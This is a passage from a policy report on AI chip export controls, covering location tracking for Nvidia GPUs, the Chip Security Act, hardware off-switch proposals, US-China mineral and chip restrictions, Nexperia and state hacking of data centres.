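The new requirement should bring in some customers who would not have volunteered. A neocloud has to stay on good terms with Nvidia because it will want more chips. But a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and ships them straight to China has no such need and no reason to install anything. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

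It also has not set a timetable or explained exactly how it will verify locations for government audits, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. The method matters because CSET judged inventory software insufficiently secure, and Fleet Intelligence is partly inventory software. It runs on machines the customer controls, so a dishonest customer might feed it false readings. Attestation and timed signals would make this much harder, but TecnoAndroid lists attestation only for Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software also works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, though apparently without attestation.

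Honest customers have mixed feelings. International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that it would happily install Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval to buy chips. It worried more that the accompanying export rules would vilify "an entire region".

### The Chip Security Act in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible evidence of diversion. The Senate then added a companion bill to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating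 GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip firms, publicly opposed the bill, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, later told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked whether his account was accurate.

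Foster is hardly neutral, and private remarks are easy to misremember. But he knows the subject, having worked as a particle physicist and designed chips, and independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available. Nvidia's own software is better evidence than anyone's recollection. It estimates chips' locations from signal delays, and Nvidia requires some customers to use it, so the company cannot easily maintain that tracking is infeasible. It is fairer to object that the method is untested against determined smugglers. Engineers have shown that it works with a cooperative data centre, but there is no public test against a smuggler with money and time.

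Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under American investigation for suspected chip smuggling. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the company denies wrongdoing.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the final defence package. Shortly afterwards, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had not yet released the text and that Congress still had to vote on it. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

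The law's effect will depend on the Commerce Department. By Eastland's account, the department would have to require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". If the department accepts inventory software alone, American chips will comply using a method CSET considers insecure.

### Locating a chip is not disabling it

If the act passes and works perfectly, the United States could learn that a chip it sold to Malaysia is now in China, but it could not turn the chip off. The 2025 text says that the law must not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

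*The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, claims that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only establishes that the act does not require them, so Nvidia could still add one voluntarily and Congress could require one in another law.

Foster intends to propose such a law. His original plan, which Reuters reported in May 2025, was to track chips and stop any that were not properly licensed from starting up, but the Chip Security Act contains only the tracking. According to Infobae, he now says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each chip verify its licence before going online.

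Remote shut-off would make mistakes much more harmful, because an error in a licence check would stop an honest customer's data centre. After an error in a location check, the customer might only have to explain itself to an inspector.

### China and the H20

Chinese officials say they already suspect American chips of having tracking and remote shut-off functions. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export limits. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology as mature.

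Nvidia denied the accusation, TRT World notes, saying "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." No outsider has publicly shown that the H20 has a backdoor, but the manufacturer's denial is difficult to verify because hidden circuits are difficult to find.

Two weeks later Reuters revealed that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. The trackers were in the shipments, not in the H20's circuits, but they can't have helped Nvidia reassure Chinese customers.

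That August, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from about $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Fear of backdoors explains at most part of the drop. The US government had blocked H20 exports for several months in between, and Nvidia blamed the missing orders on both geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors.

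China also has a commercial motive for casting doubt on American chips. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that China generally discourages companies from buying them so that domestic suppliers such as Huawei can grow. It has made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. A government that really believed these chips were under American control would probably be less willing to make exceptions, although it might accept the risk for a shopping app but not for military systems.

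According to Eastland, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October 2026, so Chinese demand had evidently survived the accusation. The longer-term danger for American firms is that other countries start to share the suspicion. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), asks whether controls built into chips will preserve foreign buyers' trust. A mandatory off-switch would make that trust harder to preserve, because sellers would be openly telling buyers that their chips could be shut off.

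### An off-switch in thousands of pieces

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) is the most detailed public proposal for a hardware off-switch. It proposes spreading thousands of tiny "security blocks" across each chip, because an attacker would only need to break one component to defeat a single switch. Each block would control a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

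A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to an authoriser, which might be a government regulator.
3. If the authoriser agrees, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that number, and the owner loads the licence onto the chip.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
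5. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

This is a dead man's switch, meaning the chip stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission. Nobody has to send an "off" signal, which would never reach a smuggled chip in a shielded building with no internet connection.

The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs about 40,000 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. For 10,000 blocks the share is

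10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

An owner cannot reuse old licences, because each licence fits only one random number. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block received two licences a day for five years, the authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences. The random numbers are 128 bits long, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 36 trillion divided by 2^128, or one in 10^25.

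The main design also avoids the weakness that threatens timed signals. The chip stores only the authoriser's public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so an attacker who read every transistor on the chip still could not forge a licence.

Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret project that has a billion dollars and expert engineers but no state backing, and that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The defence would not have failed if the project unlocked only a handful, because a handful cannot train a frontier model. The harder case is a state that works on the chips openly and may have helped to make them. Either attacker would have to get past most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits next to them, whereas an attacker in computer security usually has to succeed only once.

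Petrie's argument is persuasive, but the design is still on paper, and no one has built the chip and attacked it. Petrie assumes that the tools for editing circuits remain too coarse for the smallest transistors, and that an attacker can't disrupt thousands of blocks at once by manipulating the chip's voltage. Petrie also assumes that no useful calculation can avoid the blocks, which the designers would have to confirm by checking every path through the chip.

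Petrie suggests catching manufacturers that sabotage the blocks by taking apart a sample of chips and photographing their circuits. At the speed of the tests at Ruhr University Bochum, this would take far too long for a chip as big as the H100.

Accidental failures are another thing to test. Thousands of blocks are thousands of parts that can break. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, the chance that at least one of 10,000 would fail is

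1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

A chip might be able to work around a broken block, but the easier this is, the more it helps someone who breaks blocks on purpose.

Chips already in use would be unaffected, since nobody can add circuits to a finished chip. Petrie had earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, which would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat.

### Would an off-switch be a prize for attackers?

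Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. One of his examples was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that let the government use stored keys to read messages. A researcher soon found a flaw in it, and the project failed.

The example is less damning than it sounds, because the flaw let users escape the government's access but did not let criminals take it over. Reber's broader point still deserves an answer, because an attacker who gained control of an off-switch could stop every AI data centre that used it, whereas Iran had to send a drone to each building.

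Petrie's design partly addresses this because it has no "off" command to steal. A thief who gets the authoriser's keys can issue unlimited licences, which defeats the switch but leaves the data centres running. To shut the data centres down, an attacker has to prevent new licences from arriving, by cutting communications or destroying the keys.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that chips would keep running if communications were cut and operators would have time to find another route. In an emergency, a courier could carry the licences on a storage device. This should be enough for a damaged cable, but it would be less reassuring to a country under attack, because licences would be one more thing it had to deliver before its computers could run.

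Destroying the keys would be much worse, as it would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends several encrypted backups in different places, and a rule that several independent parties must cooperate to use the keys. But the protection against theft and the protection against destruction pull in opposite directions. Suppose five organisations each hold one share of the key and keep no other copies:

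| Shares needed to issue a licence | Shares a thief must steal | Shares a saboteur must destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three of five shares is a reasonable compromise. Backing up each share would make sabotage harder still, but it would also give thieves more copies to steal. Separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from any one theft but not undo it, because Petrie builds the public key into the circuit. That prevents tampering, but it also stops the authoriser from giving a chip a new key after somebody steals the old one.

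Good engineering could therefore make an off-switch hard for outsiders to attack. It would still be a new target, because someone who destroyed a key on another continent could stop chips that would otherwise keep working. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous it would be for smuggled chips to keep running, and people disagree about that far more than about the cryptography.

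None of these protections helps a buyer who is worried about the authoriser itself, because the switch is designed to stop the chips if, for example, the American government decides not to renew a licence. Petrie leaves open who should decide, and mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. A buyer's government could ask to hold a share of the key, but the switch would not restrain it if that share were enough to license chips by itself. With a smaller share, the other holders could still shut down its data centres by refusing to sign.

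## How are chips, tools, materials and cloud services withheld as pressure?

Governments more often block the sale of chips than try to disable chips a customer already owns. Blocking sales requires no off-switch built into the chip, and it works just as well for metals, machines and rented computing. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since 2022, and China has restricted American access to minerals used in chipmaking. By late 2026, each country had suspended some of its restrictions in exchange for the other doing the same.

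### How a chokepoint becomes leverage

A government can use a chokepoint as leverage if the buyer has few other suppliers, would need a long time to find or build another, and believes the government can make the supplier obey.

Replacing a supplier is slow because a chipmaker must first *qualify* any new material or machine, which often takes months of testing to make sure it doesn't ruin the chips.

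The United States can compel domestic suppliers fairly easily, but for foreign ones it relies on the *foreign direct product rule*, which requires an American licence for some goods made abroad if their maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses some of these. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, applied the rule to any firm making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In 2024 Reuters reported that BIS had ordered TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes most of its chips in Taiwan, to stop supplying certain advanced chips to Chinese AI customers.

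Using this leverage tends to wear it out, because a cut-off changes what buyers expect. The US Geological Survey's central estimate is that losing Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion. Suppose officials think there is a 1 percent chance of that happening in a given year. The expected loss is then

0.01 × $3.4 billion = $34 million a year

and a domestic refinery that needs a larger subsidy than that looks like a waste of money. If China then imposes a ban and officials raise their estimate to 20 percent, the expected loss becomes $680 million a year and the refinery looks cheap. The percentages are invented, but they show why a threat that nobody has carried out can last longer than one that somebody has.

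The supplier's government can slow this down by lifting the ban. Cheap material returns to the market, and the new refinery has trouble selling its more expensive product. A series of short suspensions may be worse for investors, who can't tell which price to plan for.

### American controls on chips and chipmaking

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, along with some of the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions that fell just below the limits, the A800 and H800, after cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

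A year later BIS replaced its link speed test with tests of computing power and *performance density*, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* notes that the 2023 rules also extended licensing to more countries, because Chinese buyers were using intermediaries. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less computing power but plenty of fast memory.

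In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to memory with the rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to the Congressional Research Service, that year's measures restricted high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging tools, and affected South Korean firms operating in China. BIS also added 140 Chinese organisations to its *Entity List*, which means they can receive controlled goods only under licence. Japan and the Netherlands had meanwhile agreed to align their controls on chipmaking tools more closely with American ones.

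Chip designers need specialised software, and American firms sell much of the best. In 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security told these firms that they would need licences to sell it in China. It withdrew the requirement that July in exchange for China's agreement to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies.

Policy on finished chips has also moved back and forth. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved H20 sales on condition that the US government received 15 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences for the stronger H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The new rule limits exports of a product to China to half the volume sold to American customers, and the government raised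 tariffs on the same class of chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The permission has lately had little practical effect. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling the H200 to China, by Eastland's account.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy H100s could still rent them in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. Firms generally believed this was legal, and BIS had advised that renting out computing power was a service and did not count as an export.

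In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups with different limits on chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and there was no clear replacement for the next eighteen months.

BIS released one on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know that it will give companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic, that is

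1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

TechCrunch put the limit at about 750 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's "more advanced chips", which fits the newer Blackwell generation. The limit is low by either estimate, since Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had more than 600 times as much computing power even by the older figures.

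The rule also applies after delivery. A data centre in Thailand that bought its chips for local customers needs permission before it switches them to a Chinese customer, even if someone else imported the chips. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

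A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

The legal basis for these restrictions is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over cloud services, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rentals, which will surprise data-centre operators who relied on its earlier advice.

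### The bills attached to the defence budget

The *AI Overwatch Act* would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months, and would limit Chinese companies' use of such chips in foreign data centres. BIS can reverse its own rules when a president wants a trade deal, as it did with design software, but it could not waive a ban written into law so easily.

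The *MATCH Act* concerns chipmaking tools. As introduced in April 2026, it would have given allies 150 days to adopt restrictions like America's, after which the United States would impose its own on their companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The bill covers deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before EUV, and names five Chinese chip companies. Its sponsors worry that these companies buy equipment for older plants and later move it to advanced ones.

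Eastland reports that negotiators have since replaced a proposed ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a softer rule, under which ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to do the work. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and parts, so a seller can keep exerting pressure for years after the sale.

Both bills gained support after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed. Lau and colleagues recount that American officials suspected the former executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset, an allegation China rejects. In early December congressional leaders cleared both bills for the same defence package as the Chip Security Act.

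### China's minerals and its own market

In August 2023 China began requiring exporters of gallium and germanium to obtain government approval. This raised prices sharply and sent buyers rushing to find other sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. In December 2024, just after the new American controls on memory, China banned exports of both metals, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States.

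Rare earths gave China more leverage. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of these elements, and magnets containing them, which are used in hard drives, cooling fans and cars, soon ran short. China exported 1,238 tonnes of magnets that May, about 74 percent less than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs figures. In Europe the price of dysprosium, one of the seven, roughly tripled within a month to about $850 a kilogram, according to the price agency Argus. Ford had to stop production at its Chicago plant for a week. The United States made its concession on design software in July.

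In October 2025 China announced much broader rare-earth controls. It suspended them a month later, along with the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. The United States in turn suspended its *Affiliates Rule*, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that BIS has not repealed the rule and could bring it back without further notice.

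China still restricts mineral exports by requiring licences and banning sales to American military users. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, made the same point in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), adding that the latest extension of the suspension lasts only two months.

China can also refuse to buy. It discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In September 2025, its market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of an earlier antitrust settlement. The Congressional Research Service suggests that China may be using such complaints to press for better chips and looser controls on memory. This would explain why China turned away chips when it was short of computing power. A simpler explanation, which may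 also be true, is that China wanted to reserve customers for Huawei.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company, makes simple chips that often cost a few cents each. In late September 2025 the Dutch government took control of it on national security grounds. Officials feared that its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, would move its technology to China. Zhang, who founded Nexperia's parent company, Wingtech, lost his post.

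China responded in October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages many of the chips the company makes in Europe. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz looked for substitutes, according to The Independent's *Dutch court hears arguments in Nexperia mismanagement case*. Carmakers can't finish a car that is missing one of these chips, however little the chip costs, which is Akimitsu's point about losing an input altogether.

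China lifted the block after the October summit, and the Dutch government gave up control in November, but the company stayed divided. The Dutch headquarters stopped sending *wafers*, the silicon discs that carry unfinished chips, to the Chinese plant and accused its managers of ignoring instructions. Each government could command the half of the company in its own country, but the two halves relied on each other.

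Nexperia has sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion in damages, and a Dutch court has granted an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). In November 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the order has no force in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* in the state newspaper Global Times. Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70 percent of their value that year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

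The table gives the position of the main measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Position | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| US licences for H200 sales to China | Available case by case; Nvidia has stopped selling | None set |
| US remote-access rule | In force | 17 February 2027, for existing services |
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts | In the final defence package, not yet law | Vote pending |
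| Remote Access Security Act | Through the House only | Lapses 3 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended; licences and military ban remain | 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule on 17 November, but a week later it extended the suspension of its US minerals ban. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) notes that this brought the suspension roughly into line with the rest of the truce, so most of these measures come up for renewal within the same few weeks.

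### Taiwan and the Gulf

America's chip controls depend heavily on Taiwan, which China claims as its own. A blockade of the island could cut off the United States' supply of new AI chips much faster than any mineral ban. It would also cut off whatever China still gets from Taiwan, but China already has to manage with fewer of the best chips.

TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona too, but in 2025 it was still sending American-made AI processors to Taiwan for packaging. An American plant adds little security as long as its chips have to cross the Pacific before anyone can use them.

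Taiwan's government has also tried to use chip exports as pressure. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had been pressing Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria, but it suspended them within days. Taiwan probably has more to lose than most from being seen as an unreliable supplier, because its customers' dependence on its chips helps protect it.

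The war in the Gulf exposed how much Taiwan's chip plants depend on imported gas. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and before the war Qatar supplied between a quarter and a third of its liquefied natural gas. Taiwan's rules required stocks of only about 11 days' worth of gas. Chip plants need uninterrupted power, so a gas shortage could hurt production even if no chipmaking material ran out.

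Qatar's gas and most of its helium leave by sea through the Strait of Hormuz, along Iran's coast. Helium travels as an extremely cold liquid that starts to boil off after about six weeks in its container, so a ship delayed for long enough can lose cargo without being attacked. The war also halted production in Qatar, which makes the effects of blocked shipping and lost output hard to separate. Asian chipmakers coped with the helium shortage, but relying on one country and one shipping route for both gas and helium is risky for an island with small reserves.

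### When a software company stops the service

A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes. In two confirmed cases, Microsoft customers lost email and other office services after governments imposed sanctions, though those involved disagree about who was responsible.

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Associated Press reported that May that he had lost access to his Microsoft email and had switched to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged his "disconnection" but said it had never stopped serving the court itself. It is still unclear whether Microsoft decided to cut off his access or the court did so under pressure. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German alternative.

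The other case involved Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and a few days later its employees lost access to Outlook and Teams. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that Microsoft had suspended the service without notice and that neither American nor Indian law required it to. Microsoft restored the service within days. It said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU, but that does not make clear whether it thought European law required the suspension or was only being cautious.

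Neither case involved AI computing, and both customers quickly found substitutes for email. A company that trains its models on rented chips would have a harder time finding a substitute, since few providers have thousands of accelerators to spare. Chinese customers of data centres in Malaysia may face this problem in February.

### How long can a buyer hold out?

Stockpiles buy time. Suppose that a chipmaker has six months of a material in storage and needs eighteen months to qualify a new supplier. If the old supplier cuts it off today, the length of the shortage is

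time to qualify − (stock ÷ rate of use) = 18 − (6 ÷ 1) = 12 months

If the chipmaker halves its consumption from the start, the stock lasts twice as long:

18 − (6 ÷ 0.5) = 6 months

A stock that would last six months at the normal rate of use lasts twelve months if use is halved immediately, but only nine if use is halved after three months, when half the stock is already gone.

| What the chipmaker does | Stock runs out after | Months with nothing |
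|---|---|---|
| Carries on as normal | 6 months | 12 |
| Halves consumption after three months | 9 months | 9 |
| Halves consumption at once | 12 months | 6 |
| Halves consumption at once and smuggles in a quarter of its normal supply | Does not run out in time | 0 |

Rationing helps less than it appears to from the table. The chipmaker still has only six months' worth of material for eighteen months, so unless it learns to use less per chip, it loses twelve months' worth of production either way. Rationing only lets it choose when to take the loss and which customers to protect. The smuggled material, by contrast, raises the total to 10.5 months' worth.

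China has used stockpiling to soften the effect of American export controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security takes a long time to write its rules and sometimes lets sales continue for a while afterwards, which gives Chinese firms time to buy ahead. Nvidia's 2020 antitrust settlement also requires it to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of processors. Chipmaking tools are especially worth stockpiling, because a machine bought before a ban may work for many years if its owner can maintain it.

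Finding second sources and building domestic plants take longer, though both can end the dependence. Sharma's *China lifts gallium, germanium export curbs to US amid trade thaw* reports that American firms turned to suppliers in Europe and Southeast Asia when China banned exports of the two metals to the US. Western governments paid for new refining, but in November 2025 Tom's Hardware expected none of the projects to reach a useful scale within a year. Japan's experience is a reasonable guide to how slowly dependence falls. After China interrupted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian mine and built up stocks. Over about a decade, it reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from roughly 90 percent to 60 percent.

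Allies can share the cost of supply pressure. Pax Silica, a partnership the United States launched in December 2025, is meant to build AI supply chains that depend less on rivals. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* counts 24 signatories to the partnership's declaration and says it doesn't appear to be binding like a treaty. Taiwan takes part but hasn't signed. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), ten members, including Japan, South Korea, India, Qatar and Britain, signed a further declaration on 15 November 2026 that calls protecting these supply chains a shared endeavour and proposes five working groups.

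So far members have only promised to cooperate, and none has agreed to supply another with gallium or chips in an emergency. The United States also keeps leverage over its partners. Singapore signed the November declaration, and the next day BIS named it among the five countries that need licences for advanced chips.

### Smuggling as a defence

Smuggling gives a country under pressure another source of chips, whether or not its government organises it. The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 averages about 225,000 a year. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Nvidia chips are usually more powerful than Huawei's, so smuggling may have supplied a larger share of China's computing power than of its chips. Still, smuggling looks more like a supplement to China's supply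 than its main source.

The remote-access rule could make smuggling more attractive. Renting access to chips in Malaysia was convenient and apparently legal, and customers who lose that option may pay more for smuggled hardware. In August 2026, two senators proposed extending the deadline for bringing cases from five years to ten because smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*.

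American buyers have used similar indirect routes. Reuters found that in the months after China banned antimony exports to the United States, American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico rose far above their usual level. Neither country mines much antimony, and some of the oxide evidently came from China.

### Do the controls work, or do they build a competitor?

Supporters of the American controls argue that AI capability depends on how much computing power a country has now, so even a temporary shortage is worth causing. Some of the best evidence for this comes from China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. China has also reportedly pressed the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which it would have little reason to do if it could make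 enough of its own.

Opponents of the restrictions argue that each one gives Chinese firms another reason to replace American products. A former congressman writing in Townhall voted in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as if they were weapons. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American rules. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 were up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

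Huawei's growth is evidence of substitution, but it is less clear how much of that growth the controls caused. In 2014, eight years before the main controls, China set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030, and it would probably have favoured Huawei in any case. Huawei's progress has also not been entirely independent. BIS concluded in 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of American controls, and some experts told the Congressional Research Service that plants BIS had failed to list were making them. Supporters of the controls can therefore reasonably blame poor enforcement for part of what opponents call substitution.

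The satellite comparison fits AI chips better than chipmaking tools. European companies already knew how to build satellites in 1998, and Huawei already designs AI chips, but a competitor to ASML in EUV machines would have to reproduce decades of work by hundreds of specialised suppliers. Controls on tools should therefore stay effective longer than controls on finished chips, which is a good argument for the MATCH Act. But the act would also put pressure on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, and ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. If Washington uses the American parts in these companies' machines as grounds for deciding which customers they may serve, they have a commercial reason to start designing machines without those parts.

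## What does it take to keep a state's hackers and agents out of an AI data centre?

A state that cannot stop a rival from buying chips can still try to break into the data centres where the rival runs them. Its hackers might steal model weights, corrupt a training run, or leave themselves a way to cut the power and cooling during a war. Most companies have some defence against ordinary criminals, but an intelligence service has more people and money, and it can break in years before it needs the access.

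### Hackers who wait

In February 2024 American agencies and several allied governments published a joint advisory on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state. The group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, according to TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024). It had stayed undetected in some networks for more than five years, as reported in OODA Loop's *US Says China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers ‘Pre-Positioning’ for Cyberattacks Against Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

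The agencies explained their reasoning in the advisory, the Australian Signals Directorate's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. Because the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, they judged with "high confidence" that the hackers were pre-positioning themselves to move from office networks into operational technology and disrupt it. This inference about the hackers' intentions is reasonable, because a water company has few secrets that would justify hiding in its network for five years.

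The hackers are hard to find because they *live off the land*, meaning they use the administrative tools already on a victim's computers instead of installing malicious software. CISA (2024), the American cyber defence agency, warned in March that the hackers could use their access for destructive attacks "in the event of a major crisis or conflict".

In testimony to a US congressional commission in April 2026, Lin (2026) quoted the latest annual assessment by American intelligence, which predicts that Chinese cyber attacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to transport if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan. The same month, CISA and its partners described how groups such as Volt Typhoon hide behind networks of hijacked home and small-office devices. One of these networks infected more than 200,000 devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US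 Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). A data centre that blocks foreign traffic could therefore miss an attack that arrives through a hijacked router nearby.

The 2024 announcement did not list data centres among the victims. But data centres need electricity, water and communications, so hackers who can disrupt those services may not have to enter the data centre.

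AI is likely to make intrusions easier. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nevo argues that attackers can use a new AI tool quickly, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and install it across critical systems. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Data Center Security* (2026), expects AI tools to help less sophisticated groups most.

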